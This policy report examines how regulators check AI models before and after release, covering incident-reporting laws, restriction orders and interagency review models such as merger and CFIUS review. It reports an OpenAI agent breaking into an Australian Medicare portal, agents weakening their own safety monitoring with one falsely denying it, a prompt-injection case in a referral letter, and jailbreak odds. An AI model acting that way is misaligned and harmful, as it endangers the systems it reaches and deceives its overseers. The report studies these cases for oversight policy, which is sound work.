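Suppose a company builds an assistant on a hosted general model and sells it to a hospital. The assistant drafts notes, suggests treatments to doctors, answers patients' questions after they go home and orders routine tests. Under US rules, the FDA may not have authority over the note drafting, and the suggestions to doctors are exempt if they meet all four conditions. Advising patients about treatment and ordering tests without a doctor's approval would probably count as medical device functions.

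| Fault | Check most likely to catch it | Why a test of the base model may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The model explains how to make a pathogen when a user poses as a researcher | The developer's safeguard tests before release | It should not, because the fault is in the model itself |
| The assistant recommends a treatment that the hospital's guidelines no longer allow | The maker's tests of clinical knowledge | General medical tests may not include the latest guidelines |
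| The hospital's records give weight in pounds, but the assistant reads it as kilograms | Shadow deployment in the hospital | The test data has the correct units |
| Hidden text in a referral letter tells the assistant to send patient records to a stranger | Attack tests with the real tools, and a limit on where it can send data | The base model has no access to the records |
| Summaries of very long records leave out allergies | Monitoring all summaries together | The fault is rare and depends on the length of the record |
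| After an update to the model, the assistant misses urgent symptoms | Repeating the original tests before the switch | The developer did not test the update in this product |
| Doctors approve drafts without reading them | A trial with real staff, then regular audits | The fault is in how people use the product |

The error over units would make a patient who weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms, appear to weigh 154 kilograms, so a dose based on weight would be 2.2 times the correct dose. The maker might assume the hospital had checked its records, while the hospital assumed the maker had tested the connection. They should therefore agree in their contract who runs the shadow deployment, and the assistant should not place real orders until it is complete. The missing allergies could be just as dangerous, but if the tool that writes the summaries is not a device, the FDA will not have reviewed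 it.

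## Checkpoints while a model is in operation

After release, a model handles requests that no tester tried, and its developer keeps changing it. An authority can require incident reports, check the model again after an important change, and restrict it if the danger is serious enough. These measures usually depend on the developer noticing a problem and reporting it, which can take months.

### Which incidents developers must report

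California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of a "critical safety incident". The text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- One of the catastrophic risks that the law defines leads to actual harm.
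- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

Lawmakers narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The theft of a frontier model's weights is therefore not reportable under the first category until someone is hurt, although a warning would be most useful before then.

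The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for reporting harm involving a model. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces these deadlines, which depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadlines apply if the developer reasonably suspects that the model contributed to the harm, even indirectly.

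| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | Enforcement of the AI Act's duties began in August 2026 |
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | Has facts that support a reasonable belief | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
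| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and its Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

All three states also require developers to report an incident to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the 72-hour rule as a marked departure from California's law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, every frontier developer must report, but only large ones face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

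A developer that does not look for incidents can still meet any of these deadlines. The EU code therefore requires developers to search news reports, police reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. In Illinois, large developers will have to publish how they identify incidents, and from 2028 an outside auditor will check whether they follow their own procedures.

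### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards that public models usually have was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

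The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read some internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent reached four Australian government systems in total.

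The Medicare breach took place on June 18, US time. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier agent runs, and by August 12 its security team had recorded the Medicare incident. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 55 days to record the incident and at least 29 more to tell the Australian government.

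Counted from August 12, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by 26 days, the EU code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks by 24 days, and California's 15-day deadline by 14 days. No deadline could have shortened the first 55 days, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done.

It is also doubtful that any of these rules would have applied. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing in the published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI, so the breach probably falls outside all three state definitions. The EU code covers serious cyberattacks, but the victim was Australian, and OpenAI could argue that a breach that did not involve patient data was not serious. Küsters's doubt about whether the AI Act covers pre-market testing also applies here.

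The Australian government was slow to react as well. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on September 15, but the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until nine days after the email. Illinois requires each large developer to name three people officials can contact. Developers would also need a contact at each authority who can respond at any hour. A report to a Californian office would not necessarily reach the Australian government.

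Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The EU code provides for both early and complete reports. A developer first files what it knows, adds information at least every four weeks, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The state laws also let developers amend a report later.

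OpenAI looked back at what its agents had done in earlier months only after a victim noticed the Hugging Face attack. The review that followed led the company to look for other incidents. By October 16, it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This is close to the deception the state laws describe, but a report is due only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI said the agents might just have been too persistent, though it had no satisfying explanation. Under the state laws,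 the company would be the first to judge whether such a case is reportable.

### Too many reports, or too many secrets

A broader definition would bring in more early warnings, but it might also overwhelm an agency with minor ones. Suppose 15 developers each report 20 near misses a month, and an official needs four hours to assess each report. The work would take 1,200 hours a month, enough to occupy seven to eight full-time officials. The EU code's drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, but they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

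Existing rules reduce the burden on officials. Under the EU code, a developer can combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the first incident. If this reduced the 300 monthly reports in the example to 60, officials would need only 240 hours. The code does not require separate reports for near misses, but a developer reporting a serious incident must include any pattern of near misses that seems connected to it. The European Commission has published a standard template, which MLex (2025) says is meant to make reports more consistent. California must review every report from a developer but can choose which reports from the public to review. Illinois charges large developers for the cost of running its system.

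Companies that operate in several states could also have to report the same incident several times. All three state laws let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead, if the state has recognised it as at least roughly as strict, but Congress has not yet passed one. Until it does, a common form would avoid much of the duplicated work, because all three states ask for the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

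Companies worry that reports will expose trade secrets, and describing an unfixed flaw could also help attackers. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that California's legislators and governor can receive the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed. The public will get an annual summary without company names, with the first due January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

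This protects companies well but makes it hard to tell whether a report leads to any action. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the consequences of a report are unclear. The states' incident rules also do not require a developer to warn an organisation that its model attacked, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, sometimes do. A duty to warn victims would reveal little about how the model works and would let them fix the flaw sooner.

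### When a change should reopen a check

A model can become more dangerous without any incident. California, New York and Illinois require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, but their laws do not define the term. Each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could treat the same update differently.

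An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a more concrete definition. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a "post-training modification" included further training, new tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combining the model with other software. This would cover most ways of making a model more dangerous, but also many harmless changes, such as connecting it to a calendar. A rule this broad has to separate changes that need a full review from those that need only a quick test.

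Under the EU code, a developer must update its risk assessment if it has reason to think that the original argument for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include further training, more tools, more computation when the model runs, new uses, and serious incidents or near misses. Developers must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine the argument. For example, if the argument relies on a filter that blocks hacking requests, the developer might promise to reopen the assessment once the filter misses more than 5% of them.

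| Change | What may be different | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Abilities and tendencies, including some that the developer did not mean to change | Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards |
| New tools | Which systems the model can reach and damage | Attacks that use the new tools |
| Longer working time | Whether the model can finish long, difficult tasks | Capabilities at the new limit |
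| Removed safeguards | Who can use abilities that the model already had | The remaining safeguards |

An increase in the time a model may work on a task is easy to overlook because the model's weights stay the same. On AISI's simulated network Zero Energy, a five-hour limit would have stopped every GPT-6.2 Astra run before it succeeded, but a 16-hour limit would have let at least half of them finish. A developer that tested a product with a five-hour limit could not rely on the result after raising the limit to 16 hours.

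Small changes also add up, so each update should be compared with the last version that the developer or an authority assessed in full. If a developer raises the limit on a model's working time by 20% each month, no single update looks substantial, but after six months the limit is almost three times as high.

When a developer deliberately makes a change that undermines its safety argument, the code requires it to finish a new assessment before offering the changed model to customers. The developer then has five business days to send the updated report to the AI Office, but can get up to 15 more if it provides an interim report and the office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer does not need permission to proceed. An update that only adds a safeguard would not normally weaken the safety argument, so the rule should not delay urgent repairs.

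A developer must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment. Regular updates catch gradual changes that nobody reported, but an agent can do a lot of damage in six months.

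The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, puts more emphasis on watching agents while they work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing agents, four of which cover operation and monitoring: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Broadly, an agent should stay within safe limits as it runs, people should be able to stop it and understand what it is doing, and someone should remain responsible for supervising it.

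Monitoring of this kind might have stopped the Medicare breach. The agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from the first institute was a warning sign, and pausing the agent then could have prevented the second attempt. OpenAI found the incident only weeks later, among billions of old runs. Bengio and colleagues add that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, so companies also need stronger incentives to use them.

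Real-time monitoring also has weaknesses. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people may struggle to check whether that supervision works. Monitoring methods are less mature for groups of agents working together, like those in the Hugging Face attack.

Outside researchers can catch some of what a developer misses. Under the EU code, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. Developers normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and they must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. An authority could use these findings to decide when to reopen a check, instead of waiting for the developer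 to reopen it.

### Orders to restrict or withdraw a model

If a new check finds a serious danger, someone needs the power to act on it. The strongest powers differ in how quickly an authority can use them and how much it has to prove.

| Power | Who decides | What the authority must show | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed timetable | The EU's courts |
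| US export controls | The Commerce Department | In June 2026, it published no evidence | Three days after the model's public release | Very limited |
| California lawsuit | A court, after the Attorney General sues | A violation of the law, proved in court | Four months from the attack to the filing of the suit | The ordinary appeal courts |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that refuses. It can require new safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, but it can seek a recall whenever it considers one necessary and appropriate. Before requesting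 any of these measures, it can negotiate with the company and make the company's promises binding.

The US government moved much faster in June 2026. Goldstein (2026) recounts in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them.

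The order about foreign nationals was based on export control. American export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. But a hosted service usually has a customer's email address and payment details, not a record of their citizenship. That may be why Anthropic responded to the order by withdrawing both models from everyone.

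Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. The Export Control Reform Act largely exempts such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. The main federal bills would set clearer procedures, including time limits or a judge's approval. The strongest argument for the June order was the need for speed, since a way around a powerful model's safeguards could help attackers within hours. But because the department did not publish its evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the disruption, or whether the filter Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5 removed that danger.

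SB 53 gave California no power to take a model off the market. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Both sides have more protection in court than under a Friday-afternoon order, because the state has to support its claims and OpenAI can answer them. The suit cannot undo the attack, but the prospect of losing such a case may make companies more careful. That incentive is weaker for a company that expects nobody to discover the harm.

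From 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue could easily afford. If a developer has filed, the state cannot use this rule to stop a dangerous model.

### Steps short of withdrawal

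Withdrawing a model also stops its harmless uses. A hospital assistant built on it might fail in the middle of a shift unless the hospital had a replacement ready. An authority can often reduce the danger with a smaller step, and tighten or relax it as evidence arrives:

- **Rate limits** restrict how often or how long each customer can use the model, which gives the developer more time to notice an attack.
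- **Removing tools** might leave an agent able to read public websites but not to send commands to them or run code.
- **Restricting users** keeps a risky ability available to people who need it, such as vetted network defenders.
- **Filters** block dangerous requests or pass them to a weaker model, as Fable 5's do.

The effect of a rate limit depends on whether attackers can open more accounts. At the refusal rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, an attacker with ten independent jailbreak attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Suspending each account after two failed attempts would reduce this to 16%, but an attacker with five accounts would still get ten attempts and a 59% chance of success. The developer therefore also has to check who its customers are.

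Under the EU code, a developer that finds a model's risk unacceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. The code also suggests that developers start with vetted users and expand access as monitoring results come in. Limiting access at first is easier than taking it away after other companies have built products on the model.

None of these steps works well for an open-weight model, because they all depend on the developer controlling the computer that runs it. An authority could ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model, but this would not affect copies on people's own machines.

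Open models also limit how long restrictions on hosted ones remain useful. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. If that gap holds, keeping a dangerous ability in a hosted model from the public delays access by roughly that long, until people can download a model with a similar ability. Software companies could use that time to fix the flaws the model can find, and DNA suppliers could improve their screening of orders.

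## Ways for several agencies to share one checkpoint

Different authorities usually handle cybersecurity, biology, privacy and consumer protection, so a check on a language model may involve several of them. American agencies have long shared decisions about company mergers, foreign investments and genetically engineered organisms. The results depend heavily on how they share the work. Three agencies reviewed and approved an engineered papaya in two years, but an engineered mosquito passed from one agency to another and still had no approval after 15 years.

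### Why authority overlaps

Overlap between agencies is normal in American government. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* reports that the average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, offer several explanations. Congressional committees want the agencies they oversee to get a share of any new power. Lawmakers may give a task to two agencies with different priorities as a compromise, or because they want the expertise of both. Some overlap is accidental, because each Congress adds duties to older laws without knowing how they will interact.

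If nobody coordinates the agencies, some risks may go unsupervised. Five federal agencies each supervised part of the American financial system, for example, yet some companies that were not banks escaped regulation. Companies may also have to send the same evidence to several agencies or follow rules that don't match. In 2009, car makers faced a federal standard in miles per gallon, another in grams of greenhouse gas per mile, and a third from California that 13 other states had adopted. An agency investigating an attack could order an AI developer to keep users' conversations while a privacy regulator ordered it to delete them.

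Companies can also seek out the most lenient regulator. Freeman and Rossi cite accounts of the 2008 financial crisis in which banks turned to sympathetic officials at one agency to counter a stricter agency.

But overlap can also help, because a second agency may catch what the first one missed. If the regulator of offshore drilling neglects safety, a Coast Guard inspection of the same rig may still find the problem. If two agencies each miss a fault 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. As with repeated tests, the gain is much smaller if both rely on the same evidence.

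Sharing power can also protect against regulatory capture, because an industry has to win over more officials. This protection disappears if every agency must agree before the government can act, since the industry then needs to win over only one of them to block action.

Merging the agencies would avoid only some of these problems. After the September 11 attacks, Congress combined all or part of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, but disputes over drug-trafficking investigations continued. Freeman and Rossi argue that a merger may simply move a disagreement inside one organisation. A single AI department, like the one in the Ban Superintelligence Act, would still have to work with medical and banking regulators or hire its own experts in those fields.

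### Four tools for coordination

Freeman and Rossi describe four main tools: consultation, agreements between agencies, joint policymaking and direction by the President. ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, drew on their study for an official recommendation on the first three.

With consultation, one agency usually keeps the authority to decide but hears from others first. The others' influence depends on what the law requires of the lead agency.

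| Requirement | What the lead agency must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional consultation | Nothing, but it may ask for advice | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may consult other agencies before it registers a pesticide |
| Compulsory consultation | Ask for advice before it acts | Federal agencies must consult the wildlife agencies about major actions that could endanger a protected species |
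| Public response | Publish the other agency's comments and its own reply | The EPA must do this for pesticide rules if the agriculture or health department comments within 30 days |
| Default position | Follow the advice unless it conflicts with the law, and publish its reasons if it doesn't | The federal energy regulator must do this when it licenses hydropower projects |
| Concurrence | Get the other agency's agreement | The Interior Department needs the EPA's agreement before it issues rules on coal-mining waste |

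In practice, advice can be almost as strong as a veto. Formally, the wildlife agencies only give advice, but an agency that ignores it risks penalties and may lose in court. Optional consultation adds little, since agencies can generally talk to each other anyway.

Consultation takes staff time at both agencies, and it often comes too late. When the government's ocean scientists raised concerns about drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, the drilling regulator had apparently already made its decisions. Freeman and Rossi therefore want agencies to start working together before the lead agency settles on a view. They also want the lead agency to help pay for the technical work, because a consulted agency with no budget for it is unlikely to contribute much.

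An agreement between agencies, usually called a memorandum of understanding, sets out who does what. Officials can write one fairly quickly and change it easily, but courts generally can't enforce it. In 2006, nine agencies signed an agreement to speed up permits for power lines across federal land. It had little effect, and applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. The agencies signed a new agreement in 2009 that named a lead agency for each type of project, set deadlines and created a single shared file.

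Agencies can also write a rule together. A joint rule binds companies as well as the agencies, which can change it only through a new public procedure. The EPA and the federal road-safety agency did this to align their car standards. Their staff often met daily, compared their computer models of what new technology would cost, and agreed on one set of reports for manufacturers. They also had to reconcile their laws. The road-safety agency could let a manufacturer pay fines instead of meeting the standard, but the EPA could not, so the agencies created a separate route for small manufacturers.

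Writing a joint rule takes a lot of work, and joint rules made up only 3.9% of federal rules in 2010. For language models, a joint rule would suit definitions and reporting forms, which developers need to stay the same. It would suit test thresholds less well, because agencies may have to change them several times a year.

The President can order agencies to cooperate, set deadlines and settle their disputes. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, for example, gives several agencies roles in reviewing models' cyber abilities. A presidential order can take effect quickly, but it has less force over independent agencies, and the next president can cancel it. Congress can instead require coordination by law. *Congress's Agency Coordination* (Shah, 2018) warns that such laws may make it unclear who in the executive branch is accountable for a decision.

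Consultation, agreements and joint rules work best when the agencies already want to cooperate. Freeman and Rossi conclude that when agencies strongly disagree, someone needs the authority to decide. In 2010, for example, Congress created a council that can help resolve disputes between financial regulators.

### Merger review

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the antitrust division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) both enforce American merger law, and they share one notification system.

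1. For most large deals, the buyer and the seller must each file a form with both agencies.
2. If the deal needs a closer look, the agencies agree which of them will investigate. They call this step "clearance".
3. The companies normally wait 30 days, or 15 days for some cash offers and bankruptcy sales. If neither agency acts in that time, they can complete the deal.
4. The investigating agency can demand more documents, in what is called a Second Request. It then normally has another 30 days, starting when both companies have substantially complied.
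5. If the companies won't drop or change the deal, the agency normally has to persuade a court to stop it.

According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, Congress created the standstill period in 1976 because companies often completed harmful mergers before the agencies had time to examine them, and an agency that later won in court often couldn't get the merger undone.

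In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals. The FTC and DOJ had the power to issue a Second Request, the most demanding stage of review, in 1,944 of these. They opened an initial investigation in about 190 and issued 41 Second Requests, 20 from the FTC and 21 from the DOJ, so almost 98% of the deals avoided that stage. The agencies took action against 18 deals, including two that had not gone through the notification system. Antitrust law also covers small deals, so a company that doesn't have to file can still face a challenge.

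In one of the 18, Edwards Lifesciences wanted to buy JenaValve. The FTC objected that the deal would combine the only two companies with ongoing clinical trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. Because of the wait, the companies were still separate when a court blocked the purchase, and Edwards then dropped it.

Clearance depends on the two agencies getting along, which they have not always done. In 2002 they agreed in advance which industries each would handle, but abandoned the agreement within three months after a senator with influence over their budgets objected. A full investigation also has no fixed length, because the second 30 days begin only when the companies have handed over the documents.

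The public often doesn't learn why an investigation ended. Akin's *Agency Time Report* (2026) finds that the agencies published formal statements on only a fraction of the known Second Request investigations that closed in 2025. This makes it hard for other companies to learn from past decisions and for outsiders to judge whether the agencies were too lenient.

The FTC needs the DOJ's concurrence to set the rules for merger notification, but either agency can challenge a merger without the other's consent. A disagreement can therefore delay a new notification form without preventing either agency from acting on a particular deal. Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) advises companies to watch for another revision of the form.

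### Foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines whether foreign investments threaten national security. The Treasury chairs it, and the other eight permanent voting members include the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy. The Department of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland, agricultural biotechnology or the food supply. The Treasury normally leads each case together with an agency with expertise in the subject, such as Defense for a maker of military parts. The Director of National Intelligence supplies an analysis of the threat but has no vote.

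Companies can file either a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS must respond to a declaration within 30 days, though it may respond by asking for a full notice. A notice starts a longer process:

| Step | Time limit | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | The committee clears the deal or opens an investigation |
| Investigation | Normally up to 45 more days | The committee clears the deal, agrees conditions or refers it to the President |
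| President's decision | 15 days | The President allows, suspends or prohibits the deal |

The conditions, known as mitigation measures, might deny a foreign owner access to certain technology or require an American security officer. They let the committee reduce a specific risk without blocking the investment, but an agency then has to check for years that the company complies.

Most filings are voluntary, but the committee can examine an unreported deal, even after completion, if a member believes it may raise security concerns. Once the committee clears a deal, a "safe harbor" normally protects it from a second review unless, for example, the companies gave false information. This gives companies a good reason to file even when the law doesn't require it.

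The committee handled 347 filings in 2025, 207 notices and 140 declarations, according to Steptoe's *Insights From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). Declarations rose from 116 a year earlier. MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High* reports that 114 of the notices (55%) went on to an investigation. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports that 12% of notices, or about 25 deals, ended in mitigation, and that more companies withdrew and abandoned their plans. Presidents made four decisions in 2024 and 2025 combined.

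CFIUS cleared 67% of all deals in the first period, but that figure leaves out the days when the government had no funding. Funding gaps in 2025 delayed new cases and stopped the clocks on active ones for more than 120 days in total, longer than the whole 105-day process for a notice. A legal deadline protects companies much less if a funding gap can suspend it.

The President decides when the committee is divided, so the review still reaches a result, although that result can depend on who is president. In January 2025, President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel after the committee failed to agree. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase that June, with a security agreement.

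### Dividing biotechnology by use

The 1986 Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology explained how existing agencies would use older laws to regulate engineered organisms, without creating a new regulator. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) deals mainly with risks to plants and livestock, the EPA with pesticides and some microbes, and the FDA with food and medicines. Maize that makes its own insecticide can involve all three. The USDA considers whether the plant could harm other crops, the EPA assesses the insecticide, and the FDA looks at whether the maize is safe to eat.

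The biotechnology framework is meant to divide products by intended use, not production method. *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), finds that the production method still often triggers a review. Agencies frequently ask for the same data and rarely share it, and developers can spend months or years finding out which process applies to them. NSCEB's *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies* counts more than 15 federal offices and programmes with a role in the system.

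An unclear division of responsibility among agencies can cause long delays, as it did for the mosquito. Its developer engineered it to have only male offspring, which don't bite, and applied to the USDA for field trials in 2010. The case moved to the FDA in 2011, and the FDA worked on an environmental assessment until 2016. Responsibility then passed to the EPA, where the developer applied for new trials. These ran from 2021 to 2024, and the mosquito still had no commercial approval.

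The commission compares this with Brazil, which approved the mosquito in 2020 after a nine-year review. The comparison supports its case for faster regulation, but it also suggests that the mosquito would have taken years to assess even if one agency had handled it throughout. The papaya is better evidence that review by several agencies need not be slow. It resisted a virus that was destroying Hawaiian farms, and all three agencies completed their reviews in 1996 and 1997. They already had results from several years of field trials under the USDA, and none had to take over the case from another.

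The agencies know about many of the problems. EPA's *Reports Available* (2023) announced their joint report on ambiguities and gaps in the framework. EPA also describes plans to share more information about modified microbes and to test an online tool that developers could use to find out which agency regulates their product. But the framework has not changed since 2017. An update due in December 2024 never appeared, and President Trump later cancelled the executive order behind this work, as the National Law Review reports.

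The USDA is now taking a narrower approach by preparing exemptions for plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates. This would remove some duplicate reviews, but it would also remove the chance for a second agency to notice something the first one missed.

NSCEB wants Congress to require agreements that name a lead agency for each type of product, set deadlines and explain how to settle disputes. For non-medical products, a developer would start with a short form that identifies the lead agency. The developer would then submit one application, with extra sections for its type of product, and the agencies would have to share it. The other agencies would contribute their expertise but defer to the lead agency.

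### What carries over to language models

The merger standstill exists because mergers are hard to undo. Releasing a model's weights is even harder to undo, so the case for a similar wait is stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

A short first stage would also save work, as it does for mergers and foreign investments, if the filing shows which cases need more attention. A merger filing shows whether two companies sell competing products, but a model's training compute and intended uses are a much weaker indication of whether it can help with an attack, so the first filing would also need to include test results.

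A bigger problem is how quickly models change. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task the best public models can complete would almost double during a 105-day review. A developer might also change the model several times while waiting, whereas the terms of a merger usually stay fairly stable. A safe harbour would therefore have to cover a particular version and end after a substantial change. The law would also need to specify whether a developer must keep waiting when an agency runs out of money.

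Giving the whole case to one agency works for mergers because the FTC and the DOJ both ask whether the deal would harm competition. Agencies reviewing a language model would ask different questions, and an expert in network security can't judge whether the model gives useful advice on pathogens. The CFIUS arrangement fits language models better because the Treasury always runs the process, while its co-lead agency changes from case to case.

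Dividing the work by use, as in biotechnology, makes sense for finished products. The FDA can examine a medical assistant, and bank supervisors can examine a lending tool. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use, so every agency could claim it, or none could. If a model turns out to have an unexpected ability, its review may have to move to another agency. To avoid repeating the mosquito's history, the second agency should be able to use the evidence the first collected, and the original deadline should still apply.

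CFIUS also shows how agencies can combine classified intelligence with a company's secrets. The law requires the committee to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with some exceptions. Companies can therefore be more open with the committee, but outsiders can't check its reasoning, and the company itself may not know what it has to answer. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that a company forced to give up its wind farms through this process should have been shown the unclassified evidence and allowed to respond. Under the same principle, the Commerce Department would have had to explain more than it published when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Secrecy can also cause problems between agencies, because officials without security clearance can't meaningfully consent to a decision based on evidence they haven't seen.

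The shortage of qualified testers is the strongest practical reason to share the work. Suppose 30 models a year need a full test, and each test takes six specialists three weeks. One team would need about 12 people, assuming 45 working weeks a year. Four agencies that each ran the same tests would need 48, and they would compete with each other and with AI companies to hire them. The Treasury set up a small version of such a shared team in 2025, when it created an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to examine investments for CFIUS.

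But a single team could pass the same mistake to every agency. The agencies could reduce this risk by sharing the long, expensive tests and keeping a few specialists of their own to repeat the most important ones with different methods.

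## The United States review of models with advanced cyber abilities

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a shared US review of AI models that are good at hacking. He signed it about two months after Anthropic revealed how well its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws. Much of the review is secret, and because Congress has passed no law establishing it, it depends on presidential direction and companies' cooperation.

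### Who does what under the order

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to design the process. They are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian ones. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and NIST, the standards institute in the Commerce Department. The process has four steps:

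1. The agencies develop a classified test of cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it.
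4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that organisations such as those running critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences before others get it.

The thirty-day period is a maximum, so a developer that plans to give partners a model on October 31 could give it to the government on either October 1 or October 26 and comply with the order. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

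The NSA director must consult other officials about whether a model is covered but does not need their agreement. NIST and the Treasury help with the design, but the director does not have to consult them on this decision. The order does not name a single lead agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA as the lead for the test and the Treasury for the voluntary framework.

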